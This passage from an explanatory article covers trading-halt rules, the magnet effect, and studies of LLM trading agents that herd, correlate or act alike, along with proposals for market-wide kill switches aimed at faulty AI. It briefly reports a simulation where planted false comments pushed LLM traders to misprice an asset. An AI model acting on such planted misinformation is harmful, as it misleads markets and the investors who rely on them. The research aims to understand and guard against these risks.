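A known threshold can change behavior before the market reaches it. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell early, which pulls the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know that trading will halt if prices fall to a set threshold, and who plan for it. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can normally cut their positions as prices fall, but they can't during a halt, so selling becomes more urgent as the threshold gets closer. The model predicts higher volatility, more trading and a greater chance of a halt near the threshold.

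Suppose an index is down 6%, trading halts at an 8% drop, and the index typically moves one percentage point in the time left before the close. By a rough calculation, the chance of reaching the threshold is about 5%. If nervous selling raises the typical move to 1.5 points, the chance rises to about 18%.

In the model, a halt can make investors better or worse off overall, according to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt does more good when investors trade mainly out of irrational speculation than when they trade mainly to share risk.

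Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the level that triggers a market-wide trading halt.

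Other evidence points the other way. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where a share that hits its price limit goes into a short auction. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms concluded that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rule. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Hui Chen questioned whether such frequent pauses were necessary during a major fundamental shock.

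Traders may speed up a fall by rushing to sell before a trading halt, but this effect is hard to measure because bad news can also make prices fall quickly near the threshold. On 6 November 2026, the KOSPI opened 2.2% lower and was down 8.5% two minutes later. Traders may have been trying to sell before the halt, but US technology shares had also plunged overnight. A fair test would compare similar falls with and without a threshold nearby.

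The side effects of a trading halt probably depend on how the rule is designed. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a theoretical model, that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price has weaker side effects. Other traders are less likely to race to trade ahead of a private account's limit because they can't see it, unless thousands of accounts use the same published default.

### Do AI traders move together?

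In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding with four LLMs in place of 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and can buy, sell or do nothing. Herding means ignoring the signal to follow earlier trades.

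Depending on the version of the game, the LLMs bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In the main experiments, the LLMs never followed the crowd. This was partly a mistake, because they often ignored the information in other people's trades. When the researchers told them when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions in one version.

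Small changes in presentation could also produce shared errors. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four models, got every decision backwards. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as it had before the color change.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested a different danger, a run on a fund. In it, 30 AI investors in a fund of 50 choose whether to redeem their shares now for a payoff of 1 or to stay. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a discount, which lowers the payoff for those who stay. When the fund's prospects score 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems but 0.79 if the other 29 do.

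The study compared Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, with copies of an LLM, DeepSeek's R1. Both types redeemed when prospects were very poor and stayed when they were very good. In between, the Q-learning programs all switched at the same point, while the LLM copies split because they made different guesses about the others.

Adding a risk of default, without changing the average payoff, barely affected the LLMs, but the Q-learning programs began to run from healthy funds. They redeemed even at scores around 0.8, where staying was better whatever the others did. An occasional zero payoff taught them to avoid staying, so they had few chances to learn that staying was better.

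*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) adds to the concern about LLMs. The study gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining behavior was. Whether they shared a developer made no significant difference to that similarity.

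Similar errors don't cancel out when models are averaged. In the experiment, a single model's remaining behavior had a variance of 0.021. Averaging ten models would reduce it to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the models were independent, and no number of models could bring it below 0.010.

The statistics overstate the strength of the evidence on capability because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, with each model appearing in six pairs. Ross and colleagues note that the leftover behavior also includes responses to price trends and analysts' views, which may be sensible.

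One experiment put LLMs into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the more LLMs there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. But when every LLM read eight comments falsely claiming that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high, the price in an all-LLM market strayed five to seven times as far from true value as it did in a market of random traders.

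These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measure different things. Hansen and Lee tested whether agents with private signals would copy each other, while Ross and colleagues tested whether models given the same information would respond alike. Agents that never copy each other can still sell at the same moment because they have all read the same headline.

Anand and colleagues found that copies of one LLM disagreed only where the best choice depended on guessing what others would do. A severe shock with an obvious response is therefore more likely to make LLM agents act together than an ambiguous one. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model per scenario, which hides some of the disagreement between copies of a model.

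Using several models may not prevent agents from reacting to a shock in the same way, because most orders can still come from one model. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families, including Mistral. In one test, adding explanatory text to a layoff announcement raised the Mistral agents' share of orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the group went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders.

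The three families were small, older models, and in a later study of six other events, the family that gained often depended on the wording. No agent in these four experiments had a rule that forced it to sell, so the loop in the ten-account example remains untested with LLMs.

### A market-wide switch for faulty AI

In the June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the idea of building public policy aims into agents' objectives.

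The Bank of England is studying the problem with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLMs and rule-based programs manage portfolios under the same conditions. The project aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS lists it as ongoing and gives no results yet.

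The case for a switch that halts only trading agents is that limits on individual accounts can't stop a selling loop and may make it worse. A faulty update to a popular model could affect thousands of accounts at once, including retail accounts with no triggers of their own. An ordinary circuit breaker would also stop human traders who might be willing to buy.

South Korea already has something close to such a switch. Its "sidecar" suspends program trading for five minutes when futures on the main share index move 5% and stay there for a minute, while ordinary orders continue. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) counts 49 uses on the KOSPI by 23 September 2026, against 26 in 2008, and notes that the rule can't easily distinguish a real disruption from a brief imbalance caused by one large trade.

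The sidecar's record is discouraging. On 28 and 29 July, shares kept falling after it fired, and the full circuit breaker followed (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). Critics said that orders pile up during the five-minute suspension and that investors may rush to trade before it begins. Others blamed an overheated market. The US scrapped its own sidecar in 1999. Thailand tried a longer suspension on 4 March 2026, when its exchange asked members to stop program trading for the rest of the day after a market halt (MGR Online, 2026, *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด*).

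A switch for AI would face harder problems:

- **Who decides.** An exchange can apply a price rule in seconds but can't tell whether a model is faulty. The CFTC and SEC took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 crash. A model's developer might recognise the fault sooner, but it can't see its customers' positions.
- **What it measures.** A price fall doesn't reveal its cause. EU exchanges require firms to flag algorithmic orders, but the flag covers simple programs as well as LLM agents, and a person may place an order that an LLM suggested.
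- **Trapped hedges.** A switch could allow only orders that reduce risk, but an exchange sees only its own trades. A sale that looks like a new bet may be one half of a hedge whose other half is on another exchange.

A switch could also remove agents that are helping to stabilize the price, as LLMs with accurate information did in the simulation by Ross and colleagues. Anand and colleagues recommend safeguards that work for any type of trading AI, which favors ordinary circuit breakers over a special switch.

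Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists who study AI and financial crises, propose automatic support instead. They argue that AI will speed up crises, so central banks that wait to decide case by case may act too late. A central bank could announce in advance that it will lend or buy on fixed terms once stress reaches a set level. If traders believe the promise, they have less reason to run, and the central bank may never need to act.

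In the ten-account example, suppose an official buyer will buy any amount of shares once prices are down 5%. It would buy about $14 million of shares during the first round of sales. Each account's loss would stop at about $465,000, so the second round would not start.

That works well if the shares are worth more than 95% of their old price. If the news justified an 8% fall, the public would have overpaid the accounts for their shares. Owners who expect such help may also take more risk beforehand. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that traders could exploit a badly designed facility. Central banks have far more experience supporting lending and bond markets than buying shares, so the proposal would be easier to apply in those markets than in the ones where STEWARD and AllPath trade.
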